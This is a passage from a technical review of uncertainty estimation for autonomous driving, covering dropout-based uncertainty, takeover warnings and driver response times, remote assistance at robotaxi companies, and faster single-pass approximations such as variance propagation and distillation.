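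Bad weather remains the least tested condition. Chan and colleagues collected 85 more images of night scenes and extreme weather such as snowstorms, but excluded them from their results because they differed too much from the training data. Blum and colleagues tested the easier task of using uncertainty to find wrong labels of known classes, on a mixture of data that included real fog. Dropout's predictive entropy had a higher average precision than softmax entropy, 73.8% against 68.4%. But the dropout network's mean IoU was only 30.3%, compared with 45.5% for the ordinary network, and average precision rises when errors are more common. On Youden's index, which doesn't depend on how common errors are, dropout scored 0.42 and softmax entropy 0.44.

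### Why borders look uncertain and a strange object may not

Every training image contains borders, and the exact pixel where a pavement ends is partly a matter of the annotator's judgement, so nearly identical pixels are labelled "road" in one image and "pavement" in another. The network therefore learns to give such pixels probabilities near 0.5. It does not learn to be unsure about a strange object, because such objects never appear in training with a label of their own. The softmax must divide all the probability among the 19 known classes, and a grey box surrounded by asphalt may resemble road enough for "road" to receive nearly all of it.

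Suppose a border pixel has probabilities of 0.5 for road and 0.5 for pavement, and a pixel on the box has 0.97 for road and 0.03 for car. Their entropies are 1 bit and 0.19 bits. Any threshold low enough to flag the box also flags the border, and a typical street scene has far more border pixels than obstacle pixels.

Mutual information removes much of the border effect. In the maps of Mukhoti and Gal, predictive entropy was high along the edges of cars and pedestrians, while mutual information was high inside regions that confused the network, such as the bonnet of the car carrying the camera. But mutual information can reveal the box only if the passes disagree about it. All the passes use variations of the same trained weights, so if the box produces the same internal features as asphalt, they will all label it road. Blum and colleagues illustrate this kind of failure with an object whose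 features lay close to those of ordinary scenery. The detector in their example works directly on the features, but later layers with dropout would receive the same features.

### What the planner can do with a flag

McAllister and colleagues proposed in *Concrete Problems for Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (2017) that every stage of a driving system should pass its uncertainty to the next stage along with its best guess. Suppose the perception network detects a shape at the kerb and gives a probability of 0.6 that it is a sign and 0.4 that it is a pedestrian. If the network reports only "sign", the next stage predicts that the shape will stay where it is. If it reports both probabilities, the next stage can also predict that a person might step into the road, and the planner can slow down early.

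The appropriate response depends on the type of uncertainty. Feng and colleagues suggest slowing down or warning the driver when an object's position is uncertain. If the cause is distance, slowing down should help, because more laser points will reach the object as the car approaches. If the object is a truck unlike those in the training data, getting closer may not help, but the car can leave more room, and engineers can later add the recording to the training data.

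Passing uncertainty to later stages does not help when perception is confidently wrong. If perception gives the box on the road a 97% probability of being road, every later stage will treat the box as almost certainly safe to drive over. The system would need a separate obstacle detector or a second sensor to catch the error.

False alarms also limit how the planner can respond to a flag. In the obstacle test of Chan and colleagues, dropout produced 8.5 false detections per image. Even with a threshold chosen on the test images themselves, maximised entropy produced about one false detection for every two images and missed a third of the obstacles. A car that braked for every flag would brake too often to be usable. Requiring a flag to persist over several frames would remove brief errors, but not those caused by a patch of dirt that looks strange in every frame. None of these benchmarks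 tests the flags in a moving car, so they measure missed objects and false detections, but not how many collisions a flag would prevent or how often it would cause needless braking.

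## Handing control to a human when a driving policy is uncertain

Some experiments use an uncertainty score to slow a moving car, warn the driver or hand over control, usually in simulation. A driver has only seconds to respond, so a useful warning must be early as well as correct.

### Why averaging "left" and "right" can hit the obstacle

An end-to-end controller is a network that maps camera images directly to steering angles. Engineers train it on recordings of human driving that pair each image with the angle the driver chose. The mapping it learns is its driving policy.

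If the network predicts the steering angle as a continuous number, training usually minimises the squared error. Suppose a parked car blocks the lane, and half the drivers in the recordings steer 10 degrees to the left and half 10 degrees to the right. Predicting 10 degrees to the right gives a squared error of 0 for half the recordings and 400 for the other half, or 200 on average. Predicting 0 degrees gives a squared error of 100 for every recording, so the network learns to drive straight at the parked car.

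Michelmore, Wicker and colleagues (2019), in *Uncertainty Quantification with Statistical Guarantees in End-to-End Autonomous Driving Control*, point out that if some of a Bayesian network's samples steer left around an obstacle and others steer right, their mean aims the car at the obstacle. Dividing the steering angles into classes avoids this, because the car can follow the most likely class instead of the mean.

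### Michelmore and colleagues, 2018: a warning before the crash

In their earlier study, Michelmore and colleagues built both kinds of controller for a driving simulator. They adapted Nvidia's end-to-end network, PilotNet, and trained it on 24,496 images from a car driving at about 15 mph. One version predicted a continuous steering angle, and the other chose among 200 classes, each a quarter of a degree wide. The classifier picked the exact class only 67% of the time, but its mistakes were often only a few classes off. It crashed at most about once per lap on average, compared with twice for the continuous version.

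Both versions processed each frame 128 times with dropout. To test whether the uncertainty could identify unsafe steering, the researchers took 200 images and drew a straight line from the car at the predicted angle on each. They labelled an angle unsafe if the line left the road within roughly three seconds of travel. Mutual information separated unsafe from safe angles with an AUC of 0.77, compared with 0.64 for the variance of the continuous version. At the chosen threshold, mutual information flagged 81% of the unsafe angles and 28% of the safe ones. The labels are crude because a real controller corrects its steering with every frame and may recover from an angle that would be dangerous if held for three seconds.

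In the second test, the researchers let the car drive until it crashed and noted the uncertainty a few seconds earlier. They also noted it before normal driving. Mutual information worked best three seconds ahead, where a threshold of 0.501 flagged 73% of the readings before a crash and, again, 28% of the normal ones. They chose the lead time and the threshold using these readings, so the result is probably somewhat optimistic.

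They also report that in the first five crashes, the uncertainty first crossed the threshold between 3.5 and 7.5 seconds before impact. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the uncertainty exceeds the threshold in more than a quarter of normal readings and so will often cross it within a few seconds anyway.

### What a 28% false-positive rate would mean on the road

The 28% false alarm rate was measured on separately recorded "not crashed" readings, whose number the paper doesn't give, not on a continuous drive. If the same share of frames were flagged during normal driving, the simulator's rate of about six frames a second would produce about 100 flagged frames a minute. Neighbouring frames look alike, so the flagged ones would come in clusters, and a driver would hear fewer but longer alarms.

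However, clustering doesn't change the total time the alarm is on. If the normal readings were typical of ordinary driving, that would be about 17 seconds of every minute. Ten minutes of driving produce 3,600 frames, and about 1,000 of them would be flagged. If the car crashed once in that time, at most 30 of the flagged frames could come from the last five seconds before impact, so a driver would soon learn to ignore the alarm.

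Engineers could raise the threshold to reduce false alarms, weighing these against missed crashes as in cost-based referral. But the alarm already misses 27% of crash readings, and a higher threshold would make it miss more. They could also require the score to stay high for a full second, but that would use up a third of the warning time.

### Decision confidence and three levels of warning

In 2019, Michelmore and colleagues moved to CARLA, a more realistic simulator, and introduced a measure called decision confidence. If $d$ is the steering decision, $f_w(x)$ the output for image $x$ with sampled weights $w$, and $\varepsilon$ a tolerance, it is

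$$\eta = P\big(|f_w(x) - d| \le \varepsilon\big)$$

In practice, $\eta$ is the share of samples that agree with the decision to within $\varepsilon$. It is low when the samples are widely scattered and also when they form two groups, as in front of an obstacle. The car responds in three ways:

- If mutual information exceeds 0.45 but decision confidence is at least 0.7, the car slows down.
- If decision confidence is below 0.7, it slows down and alerts the operator.
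- If decision confidence is below 0.6, it brakes and asks the operator to take control.

The following made-up samples steer either left, near −0.3, or right, near +0.3, on a scale from −1 to 1.

| Samples left and right | Mean angle | Decision confidence | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% and 95% | 0.27 | 0.95 | Drive on, or slow down if mutual information is high |
| 35% and 65% | 0.09 | 0.65 | Slow down and alert |
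| 45% and 55% | 0.03 | 0.55 | Brake and hand over |

The researchers tested the warnings with a stationary vehicle 40 metres ahead. In unfamiliar conditions, the car using the network with mean-field variational inference avoided a collision with probability 0.00 without the warnings and 0.90 with them (both ±0.05). A car that braked every time would have done at least as well in that scene, so it matters as much that the same car drove with a safety of 1.00 and made no takeover requests in the conditions it had trained in.

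These figures come from a single obstacle scene, and the researchers set the thresholds after seeing how uncertainty behaved in earlier runs of that scene. A car on the road would meet obstacles that nobody had tuned its thresholds for. The experiment ended with the car stopping safely, so it did not test whether a person could take over.

A separate test measured how safely the networks drove through a roundabout without warnings. The training data showed only clear weather at noon. Across all weathers, the mean-field network stayed within the safety boundaries with a probability of 0.91. Although Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a slow sampling method, approaches the true posterior if run long enough, it reached only 0.77 because its varied steering took the car out of bounds more often.

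Dropout was the only method with a perfect score in the training conditions, but its overall safety fell from 0.87 to 0.58 when the researchers included rain. Even if every rainy run failed, at least a third of all runs would have to be rainy to explain this drop, so dropout must have failed in most or all of the rainy runs. The test doesn't show whether dropout's uncertainty rose in those runs, so we can't tell whether a warning system could have helped.

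### What the sampling guarantee covers

Decision confidence is an estimate from a limited number of samples. To limit the error, Michelmore and colleagues use a Chernoff bound, a standard result about averages of independent samples. The estimate is within $\theta$ of the true value with probability at least $1-\gamma$ if the number of samples satisfies

$$n > \frac{1}{2\theta^2}\ln\frac{2}{\gamma}$$

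For an error of at most 0.05 with 95% confidence, the right-hand side is 200 × ln 40, or 737.8, so 738 samples are enough. Halving the error to 0.025 requires four times as many samples, or 2,952. With the 128 passes of the 2018 study, the bound guarantees only that the error is at most 0.12, which is larger than the gap between the thresholds of 0.6 and 0.7.

The guarantee covers only sampling error. The "true value" is the share of networks that agree under the approximate posterior, not the probability that the steering is right. If a network trained with dropout on sunny recordings mistakes a reflection on a wet road for a lane marking, all 738 samples may follow it. The car would then leave its lane with a decision confidence of 1.00 and a small, valid error margin.

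The same bound applies to simulated drives. After 738 runs, the observed share of safe runs is probably within 0.05 of the true share for the same simulator, roads and mix of weather. More runs in sunshine would narrow the margin but give no information about rain. A margin of 0.05 is wide for driving, since it allows for a crash in one run out of twenty.

### Filos and colleagues: planning for the most pessimistic model

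When its models disagree, a car can brake and hand over control, or it can look for a path that scores well under all of them. Filos, Tigas and colleagues (2020) built a planner that looks for such a path in *Can Autonomous Vehicles Identify, Recover From, and Adapt to Distribution Shifts?*, using an ensemble of networks trained on expert driving. Given a scene $x$ and a planned path $y$, network $k$ computes $\log q_k(y \mid x)$, which is high if an expert would be likely to take that path. The variance of this score across the ensemble measures how unfamiliar the situation is.

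To choose a path, the planner can average the scores or use the lowest:

$$y^* = \arg\max_y \min_k \log q_k(y \mid x)$$

Leaving aside a further term for reaching the destination, these made-up scores show the difference:

| Path | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Average | Lowest | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass on the left | −1 | −1 | −10 | −4 | −10 | 18 |
| Pass on the right | −12 | −3 | −3 | −6 | −12 | 18 |
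| Slow down | −5 | −5 | −5 | −5 | −5 | 0 |

Averaging the models' scores favours passing on the left, although model 3 scores that path as very unlike an expert's. The worst-case rule favours slowing down, because no model scores it as badly as model 3 scores passing on the left. This resembles the uncertainty penalties in Kahn and colleagues' robots, except that the rule compares whole paths and the cautious choice doesn't have to be a lower speed.

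Filos and colleagues created CARNOVEL, a set of CARLA test scenes with features missing from the training town, such as hills and roundabouts. A drive succeeds if the car reaches its destination without an accident or traffic violation.

| Scenes | One model | Most optimistic model | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unusual turns | 74.3% | 68.6% | 84.3% | 87.1% |
| Busy town | 47.1% | 50.9% | 64.5% | 62.7% |
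| Hills | 70.0% | 75.0% | 97.5% | 87.5% |
| Roundabouts | 20.0% | 6.0% | 38.0% | 42.0% |

The optimistic version, which uses the highest score in the ensemble, did much worse than the other two ensemble versions, so having several models helps only if the planner accounts for their disagreement. The worst-case rule was not consistently better than averaging, and differences of a few points mean little with 40 to 110 drives per type of scene. On recorded drives from Boston, the worst-case planner predicted the actual path slightly better than a single model, with an average error of 3.29 metres against 3.64.

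Even the best version failed in more than half of its roundabout drives. Filos and colleagues tested whether uncertainty gave warning of such failures. For each method, they collected 50 scenes that led to a crash and examined the uncertainty four seconds before the crash. The variance across the ensemble was a useful indicator, but the score of a single model was not. Because every scene ended in a crash, the test is better suited to finding missed warnings than needless ones.

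In another version, the car requests a path from an expert, CARLA's built-in autopilot, whenever the variance exceeds a threshold. It then follows that path and retrains on it. In the scenes where the planner had done worst, success rose with the number of demonstrations. The researchers warn that retraining may make a network forget what it learned before, and that their method needs many examples. Because the expert was an autopilot, the experiment did not test whether a distracted human could take over in time.

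### How long drivers need

Takeover time is usually measured from a takeover request to the driver's first deliberate steering or braking. In *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025) reviewed 100 articles and cited an analysis of 520 cases in which the mean takeover time ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds across studies, with an average of 2.72. In reports from four manufacturers on real cars, the means were between 0.83 and 3.10 seconds.

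A three-second warning may be too short for many drivers even though the average time is 2.72 seconds, because the distribution has a long tail of slow drivers and the times depend on traffic. In one experiment in the review, young drivers with nothing else to do took 2.58 seconds on average in light traffic and 3.52 in heavy traffic, with standard deviations of 0.97 and 1.17. If the times follow a lognormal distribution, a common choice for skewed data, about 28% of these drivers would need more than three seconds in light traffic and 63% in heavy traffic.

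Liang and colleagues found that takeover outcomes improve when drivers get more time than they need before a takeover, but worsen when the period is unnecessarily long. Drivers may take an early request for a false alarm and not respond. The review recommends predicting how long the particular driver will need in the current situation and adding a buffer. An uncertainty score can't provide that prediction because it describes only the network.

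The danger can also continue after the driver first touches the brake. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (Wang and Zhou, 2026) covers 16,446 takeovers by 364 drivers on real roads, in cars with driver assistance that steers and controls speed while the driver supervises. It measures time to collision, the gap to the car ahead divided by the closing speed. In 2,031 cases, the car was still closing in on the one ahead when the assistance switched off. In 78.5% of these, the time to collision fell lower in the next five seconds than in the previous five. The typical conflict took another 2.1 seconds to resolve, and about a quarter were still unresolved after five seconds.

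Adding these 2.1 seconds to the average takeover time gives nearly five seconds, though this total is rough because the two figures come from different kinds of takeover. Michelmore and colleagues measured their three-second lead at a low speed, about 15 mph. Once the driver has begun to brake, a car slowing at 7 m/s², which is hard braking, takes one second to stop from that speed and 4.5 seconds from 70 mph.

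A few seconds' warning may therefore be enough for an attentive driver in a slow car, but not for someone watching a film on a motorway. The car could give the driver more time by braking as soon as uncertainty rises, as in the 2019 study, and then asking for help.

Before giving up control, the car would also need to know whether the driver is ready. Sensors can check for hands on the wheel and eyes on the road, but Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) cite evidence in *Adaptive Bounded-Rationality Modeling of Early-Stage Takeover in Shared-Control Driving* that both predict a safe takeover poorly. In their experiment with 41 drivers, a model that continually updated its estimates of the driver's perception, caution and delay predicted dangerous takeovers earlier than one with fixed estimates. The car could also ask the driver, but Feng (2026) notes in *Human-Aware Agentic Driving* that a driver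 who glances at the road and says "I'm ready" may only be complying with the request.

### Failures without an alarm

An uncertainty alarm can't help if the network is confidently wrong. In *From Awareness to Intent*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) studied what drivers do during such silent failures, when the car misses a hazard and gives no takeover request. In a driving simulator, 48 people each went through six silent failures, with hazards that included roadworks and a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked car.

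Drivers failed to intervene in 14.5% of the events. When they did intervene, they took over an average of 1.1 seconds before the collision would have happened. Drivers had about 0.6 seconds less at night, and about 1.1 seconds less when something had initially hidden the hazard.

These numbers probably underestimate the real danger. The simulator counted a takeover as successful as soon as the driver turned the wheel or pressed the brake far enough, and skipped the rest of the event. Braking at 7 m/s² for 1.1 seconds slows a car by only about 17 mph, so some of the takeovers counted as successful might have ended in a crash. The participants had also practised with a silent failure beforehand, so they knew what to look for.

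Some drivers saw coloured boxes around every object the car had detected, so a pedestrian without a box was a sign that the car had missed them. These drivers reported better awareness of the situation than those without a display, and drivers with better awareness were more likely to take over. The display had no significant direct effect on takeovers. Drivers who saw both the boxes and the car's planned path had lower awareness than those who saw only the boxes, perhaps because the combination cluttered the view. Unlike an alarm, such a display doesn't depend on the network being uncertain, but the driver has to keep watching.

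Takeovers on real roads also provide some evidence of perception failures. Wang and Zhou reviewed 749 safety-critical takeovers and found 323 in which the car was rapidly closing on a vehicle ahead. In 97 of these, the vehicle was visible in the video but missing, late or wrong in the recorded signals. The recordings can't show which component was at fault, and the study did not test whether an uncertainty estimate would have risen.

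Drivers often act without a request to take over. In 65.6% of the takeovers with braking or steering, the driver braked or steered before the assistance switched off. But the median gap was only 0.08 seconds, and pressing the brake commonly switches the assistance off, so much of this order reflects how the cars work.

### What makes a driverless car ask for help

Driverless taxis and trucks send their requests for help to staff in a remote centre. In 2026, US Senator Edward J. Markey asked seven companies, including Waymo, Tesla and Zoox, how this works. According to his office's report, *Remote Back Seat Operators*, staff help when the software cannot proceed or is uncertain how to. The report doesn't explain how the software measures its uncertainty, so it is unknown whether any of the companies uses a Bayesian estimate.

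*Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026) gives an unusual road closure as an example of when one of the trucking company's vehicles sends a request. May Mobility's staff suggest or approve driving choices that may go beyond the vehicle's pre-approved behaviour, according to the company's letter, which the senator's office published with Interiano's. That trigger is a rule about the planned action and could work without an uncertainty score.

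All seven companies refused to disclose how often their vehicles need help, but Waymo's staffing gives a rough upper limit. Waymo's *Advice, Not Control* (2026) reports about 70 agents on duty at any time for 3,000 vehicles, which drive over four million miles a week. At an assumed average of 20 mph, about 1,200 vehicles would be moving at once. If each needed help 28% of the time, the false-positive rate of the 2018 crash warning, more than 330 would be waiting for 70 agents, so Waymo's trigger must be far more selective.

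Remote staff also have a different task from a driver who takes over. *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (The Star, 2026) quotes Waymo as saying that its remote staff advise the car but do not steer it. Only a team that handles crashes and other safety incidents can move a stopped car. Tesla's operators can drive a vehicle remotely at up to 10 mph. *AURA* (Ma, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a pavement robot that works similarly to Waymo's cars. A person types an instruction or draws a path, and the robot steers. This reduced takeovers by more than 44%, although the person, not the robot, decides when to step in.

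Because the vehicle keeps driving itself, its immediate safety need not depend on a quick answer. If nobody responds, an Aurora truck is supposed to do something safe, such as pull off the motorway. At the companies that gave figures, a one-way signal between car and centre takes 80 to 300 milliseconds on average, and up to half a second in the worst case. That delay matters little when a car is waiting at a road closure but could be dangerous in moving traffic.

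The companies also told Senator Edward J. Markey that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice. However, his office cites a federal investigation into a Waymo car that illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign extended. The car had requested help and followed incorrect advice from a remote assistant.

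## Computing dropout uncertainty without repeated passes

Monte Carlo dropout runs every input through the network many times. The delay hardly matters when assessing a retinal photograph, but a car that has three seconds to warn its driver can't spend half that time computing an uncertainty score. Several methods therefore try to estimate the average and spread of the predictions from many dropout passes using a single pass.

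### What repeated passes cost

Running T passes one after another takes about T times as long as running one. Mukhoti, van Amersfoort and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty for Semantic Segmentation*, timed a large segmentation network on a workstation graphics card. An ordinary pass took 275 milliseconds per image, and five dropout passes took 1,577. A car at 30 mph travels less than 4 metres during the ordinary pass and about 21 metres during the five dropout passes. The researchers had not tuned their code for speed, but the lidar detector of Feng and colleagues was also too slow for driving.

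Engineers can reduce the running time by running the passes in parallel, if the processor has spare capacity. They can also use dropout only in later layers, so that the network computes the early features once and repeats only the rest. *Real-Time Uncertainty Estimation in Computer Vision via Uncertainty-Aware Distribution Distillation* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) compares 50 passes with a single-pass network of the same design. The 50 passes took about 20 times as long in a street-scene network with dropout only in the central layers, but 46 times as long in a distance-estimating network with dropout after almost every layer.

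Fewer passes make the score noisier. If the outputs are roughly Gaussian, a standard deviation estimated from five passes is typically off by about 35%, compared with 10% for 50 passes. An error that large can easily change which of two images a system refers first.

### Propagating the mean and variance

A unit that follows a dropout layer adds up many inputs, each randomly kept or dropped. By the central limit theorem, this sum is nearly Gaussian, so its mean and variance describe it well. Wang and Manning, in *Fast dropout training* (2013), used this approximation to replace random sampling during training. According to Duvenaud (2013), in *ICML Highlight*, this made training roughly ten times faster under certain conditions.

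Postels, Ferroni and colleagues (2019), in *Sampling-free Epistemic Uncertainty Estimation Using Approximated Variance Propagation*, apply a similar idea to uncertainty at prediction time. They calculate how the noise from dropout spreads through the network, as physicists do with measurement error. In the simplest version, each unit has a mean $m$ and a variance $v$, and each type of layer has a rule for updating them.

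**Dropout.** If the layer keeps a unit with probability $r$ and divides the kept values by $r$, the mean stays at $m$ and the variance becomes

$$v' = \frac{v}{r} + \frac{1-r}{r}\,m^2$$

When $r = 0.8$, an input of exactly 2 becomes 2.5 with probability 0.8 and 0 with probability 0.2. Its mean is still 2 and its variance is 0.25 × 4 = 1. This rule is exact because the layer drops units independently of their values.

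**Linear layer.** A unit with weights $w_j$ and bias $b$ has

$$m' = \sum_j w_j m_j + b, \qquad v' = \sum_j w_j^2\,v_j$$

The formula for the variance assumes that the inputs are uncorrelated.

**ReLU.** If the input is Gaussian with standard deviation $s = \sqrt{v}$, the output has

$$m' = m\,\Phi(m/s) + s\,\varphi(m/s)$$

$$v' = (m^2+s^2)\,\Phi(m/s) + m\,s\,\varphi(m/s) - m'^2$$

where $\varphi$ is the density of the standard normal distribution and $\Phi$ its cumulative probability. (The supplement by Postels and colleagues has a wrong sign in the first formula and $\sigma$ instead of $\sigma^2$ in the second.)

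Suppose a dropout layer with $r = 0.8$ receives the values 2 and 1, and the next unit has weights of 1 and −2. After dropout the variances are 1 and 0.25, so the unit has a mean of 2 − 2 = 0 and a variance of 1 + 4 × 0.25 = 2. The ReLU rule then gives a mean of 0.56 and a variance of 0.68. Listing all four combinations of kept and dropped inputs gives the exact values, 0.40 and 0.84. The approximation is rough here because a sum of two terms is far from Gaussian, but real units usually add up hundreds of terms.

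Without dropout, the same unit would output 0, so the average over dropout passes can differ from the output of an ordinary pass. *Single-shot Bayesian approximation for neural networks* (2023) points out that Postels and colleagues propagate only the variance. *Single Shot MC Dropout Approximation* (2020) also propagates the mean, which matters for referral because much of dropout's benefit in the medical benchmarks came from its better average.

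The assumption of uncorrelated inputs causes most of the error. It holds directly after the first dropout layer, but two units in the next layer may share an input and so rise and fall together. If two such units are perfectly correlated and each has a variance of 1, their sum has a variance of 4 and their difference a variance of 0, but the rule gives 2 for both.

For small networks, Postels and colleagues track the covariance between every pair of units, so they don't have to assume that units are uncorrelated. A layer with 100,000 units would need a matrix with ten billion entries, or about 40 gigabytes, so for images they keep only the variances. They argue that this is acceptable in convolutional networks, where each unit receives input from a small neighbourhood and correlations stay local.

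### How well propagation matches sampling

On nine small regression datasets, propagation with full covariances took 0.06 seconds, while 10,000 dropout passes took 3.3 to 5.1 seconds. Propagation was therefore 55 to 85 times faster, but almost nobody uses 10,000 passes. On one of the datasets, Boston house prices, propagation was faster only when dropout used more than about 175 passes. Its estimate of the standard deviation there was closer to the 10,000-pass result than the estimate from 500 passes was.

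Postels and colleagues also tested the method on Bayesian SegNet, Kendall and colleagues' street-scene network, which has several dropout layers in the middle. The propagated variance was much too small. It differed from the sampled variance by an average of 93.7% of the mean sampled variance. If it was too low at every pixel, its mean was about 6% of the sampled mean.

Propagation ranked pixels by uncertainty much better than it estimated the uncertainty values themselves. Across pixels sorted by uncertainty, the error rate rose in much the same way for propagation as for 50 dropout passes. A system that refers a fixed share of cases could therefore use the propagated score, but applying a threshold chosen for sampled dropout to that score would flag far too few pixels.

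In another test, they left pedestrians and cyclists out of the training classes, and the propagated uncertainty rose more for these two classes than for any other. This network had a single dropout layer, just before the final classifier. Propagation is most accurate there, but repeated passes also need the least computation, because only the last layer has to be rerun. Propagation saves the most time in networks with dropout in many layers, where its errors accumulate.

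### Newer networks

Transformers and other recent networks contain layers that the original rules don't cover. *Streamlining Prediction in Bayesian Deep Learning* (Li, Klasson and colleagues, 2024) extended single-pass prediction to transformers by treating each activation function as a straight line near the current mean. The means are then the same as in an ordinary pass until the final layer, so the ranking of cases barely changes.

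Wieczorek, de Andrade and colleagues (*Calibrated Sampling-Free Uncertainty Estimation in Bayesian Deep Learning*, 2026) use exact formulas for activation functions and a new rule for normalisation layers. These layers divide a layer's values by their spread, and the new rule adds the average propagated variance to that spread before dividing. They also multiply the variance before key layers by constants, fitted on held-out data, to offset the errors that build up with depth.

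They tested the method on networks with a learned Gaussian for each weight, not on dropout. The table shows the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC) in percent, where lower is better, for two image classification tasks and NLVR2, a test of reasoning about pairs of photographs.

| Method | Time relative to one sampled pass | ImageNet | CIFAR-100 | NLVR2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of each weight, no sampling | 0.9–1.0 | 6.26 | 2.42 | 5.61 |
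| Two sampled passes | 2.0 | 6.69 | 2.47 | 5.78 |
| Four sampled passes | 4.0 | 6.49 | 2.32 | 5.55 |
| Li and colleagues | 2.1–2.6 | 6.28 | 2.48 | 5.66 |
| Wieczorek and colleagues | 2.5–2.9 | 6.18 | 2.16 | 5.24 |

Two sampled passes did worse than no sampling on all three tasks, so a system that can run only two may be better off with an ordinary pass. The new method did better than four passes with less computation, though it roughly doubles the memory needed. The comparison does not show how it would compare with the 20 to 100 passes common in medical studies.

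The method depends on its fitted constants. When the researchers replaced them with a single constant at the output, the average AURC over six benchmarks rose from 6.20 to 6.48, slightly worse than the 6.39 for Li and colleagues' method. Constants fitted on familiar images may be wrong for images from a new scanner or images taken in fog, and Wieczorek and colleagues leave detecting unfamiliar inputs to future work.

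### Adding sensor noise

Assumed density filtering uses similar rules to calculate how noise in the input affects the output. In *Lightweight Probabilistic Deep Networks*, Gast and Roth (2018) represent every activation as an independent Gaussian. A layer may turn a Gaussian into another distribution, so the method replaces the result with the closest Gaussian, which has the same mean and variance. The first layer starts from the known noise of the sensor, such as a variance of 2 grey levels for a camera.

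This method carries the sensor's noise through the network but leaves out uncertainty about the weights, so Loquercio, Segu and Scaramuzza (2019) combined it with dropout in *A General Framework for Uncertainty Estimation in Deep Learning*. They run the network several times with dropout on, and each pass gives a mean and a noise variance. As in Kendall and Gal's method, the total variance is the sum of an aleatoric and an epistemic part. Kendall and Gal have to train the network to predict the noise, but Loquercio and colleagues can use a network that is already trained, even one trained without dropout. They try 20 dropout rates and keep the one whose variances best fit the network's actual errors.

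Their method still needs repeated passes, which the researchers call their main bottleneck. With 20 passes, it processed about ten images per second. It gives a better variance than plain dropout. The table gives the negative log-likelihood (lower is better), which penalises large errors as well as variances that are too small or too large for the errors.

| Method | Steering angles for a car | Future motion of objects in videos | CIFAR-10 photographs |
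|---|---|---|---|
| Dropout alone | −0.72 | 6.96 | 4.79 |
| Sensor noise alone | −0.89 | 5.74 | 15.2 |
| Dropout and trained noise estimate | −1.1 | 5.28 | – |
| Dropout and propagated sensor noise | −1.0 | 4.07 | 2.65 |

These results don't show how many errors an uncertainty threshold would catch. A test on a simulated drone did use a threshold. A network corrected the drone's flight model for effects such as air drag, and the controller ignored the correction when the uncertainty exceeded five times its usual level. On a figure-of-eight course, the tracking error was 0.299 without corrections, 0.255 when all were applied and 0.234 with the threshold. On a circular course, the threshold reduced the error only from 0.086 to 0.084.

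### Training one network to imitate many passes

Distillation trains a second network, the student, to reproduce the output of a slower one, the teacher. In *Dropout Distillation*, Rota Bulò, Porzi and Kontschieder (2016) trained students to match the average of a dropout network's passes. On CIFAR-10, one of their networks had an error rate of 18.15% with dropout off and 16.78% when averaged over 100 passes. The student reached 17.20% in one ordinary pass, achieving about two thirds of the improvement. On CIFAR-100, another student achieved only about a quarter of the improvement.

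This kind of student gives no standard deviation or mutual information, but it can still support referral by predictive entropy, which depends only on the average prediction. In *Dropout Distillation for Efficiently Estimating Model Confidence*, Gurau, Bewley and Posner (2018) used a similar method to improve calibration. Their results on CIFAR-10 were competitive with those from 100 dropout passes.

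Shen and colleagues also distil the spread. For each class, their student outputs a mean and a variance for the raw score. Training works as follows:

1. Run each training image through the teacher five times with dropout on.
2. Adjust the student's means and variances to make the teacher's five outputs as probable as possible.
3. Train the student on the correct labels at the same time, which keeps its predictions accurate.

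At prediction time, the student makes one pass, then draws 50 sets of raw scores from its output and applies the softmax to each. This takes little time because only the sampling and softmax are repeated. For distances, the student outputs a mean and a variance directly.

The researchers compared the teacher and the student by the area under the sparsification error curve. This area measures how far a ranking by uncertainty falls short of a ranking by true error, so a lower value is better.

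| Dataset and task | Time per image, 50 dropout passes | Time per image, student | Ranking error, dropout | Ranking error, student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CamVid, street scenes | 1.6 s | 0.078 s | 1.47 | 1.60 |
| Pascal VOC, everyday photographs | 0.51 s | 0.028 s | 4.35 | 3.82 |
| NYU, indoor distances | 0.73 s | 0.016 s | 6.01 | 6.06 |
| KITTI, distances on roads | 0.28 s | 0.007 s | 0.701 | 0.660 |

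The student was 18 to 46 times faster than the teacher and found errors about as well. It was also better calibrated on all four datasets. A student that learned only the average had a ranking error of 2.59 on CamVid, so learning the spread clearly helped.

### What a student reports on unfamiliar inputs

A dropout network's passes may give different outputs for an unfamiliar image because switching off different units changes how the network processes it. A student network instead learns to output the variance directly, and training constrains that output only for images like those used in distillation.

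Distilling on the original training images can teach the student to underestimate uncertainty, because the teacher has already learned those images and its passes agree more closely on them than on new ones. Rota Bulò and colleagues recommend using new images or, if there are none, altered training images. Random noise is a poor substitute because it looks nothing like real data. In their tests, the choice between original, altered and new images changed the error rate by at most about 0.3 percentage points, but those students learned only the average of the teacher's passes, not their spread.

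The choice of training images matters more for the spread. Shen and colleagues randomly changed the brightness, contrast and colour of the student's training images. In the version that also estimated noise, the student's ranking error on CamVid was 1.60 with these changes and 2.19 without them. The teacher's was about 1.62.

The researchers then took networks trained on CamVid and tested them on Cityscapes. Both teacher and student did poorly, but the student did better on every measure. When the researchers left pedestrians and cyclists out of training, the student's uncertainty about them also rose more than the teacher's. The researchers suspect that learning from the teacher's varied answers makes the student less overconfident, but they did not establish the cause. These results are encouraging, but Cityscapes is still a collection of daytime street scenes, so the results are little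 guide to how uncertain a student would be in a snowstorm. An engineer could not work that out from the teacher's behaviour either.

### A single-pass method without dropout

Deep Deterministic Uncertainty, which Mukhoti and colleagues tested, measures how unusual the network's features for an input are. After training, the researchers run the training images through the network once and fit a Gaussian to the features of each class. A new pixel gets a high epistemic uncertainty if its features have a low density under all these Gaussians. The softmax entropy measures aleatoric uncertainty.

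The method took 264 milliseconds per image, about the same as an ordinary pass, while an ensemble of three networks took 876. On Pascal VOC, it did better than dropout and the ensemble at most thresholds on the three patch metrics of Mukhoti and Gal. The comparison may understate how well dropout can perform, because it was run with only five passes and only the dropout layers already in the network.

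Feature density fails when the network gives a strange object nearly the same features as ordinary scenery, as in Blum and colleagues' example. The method is meant to prevent this by constraining the network to give different inputs different features.

### Faster hardware

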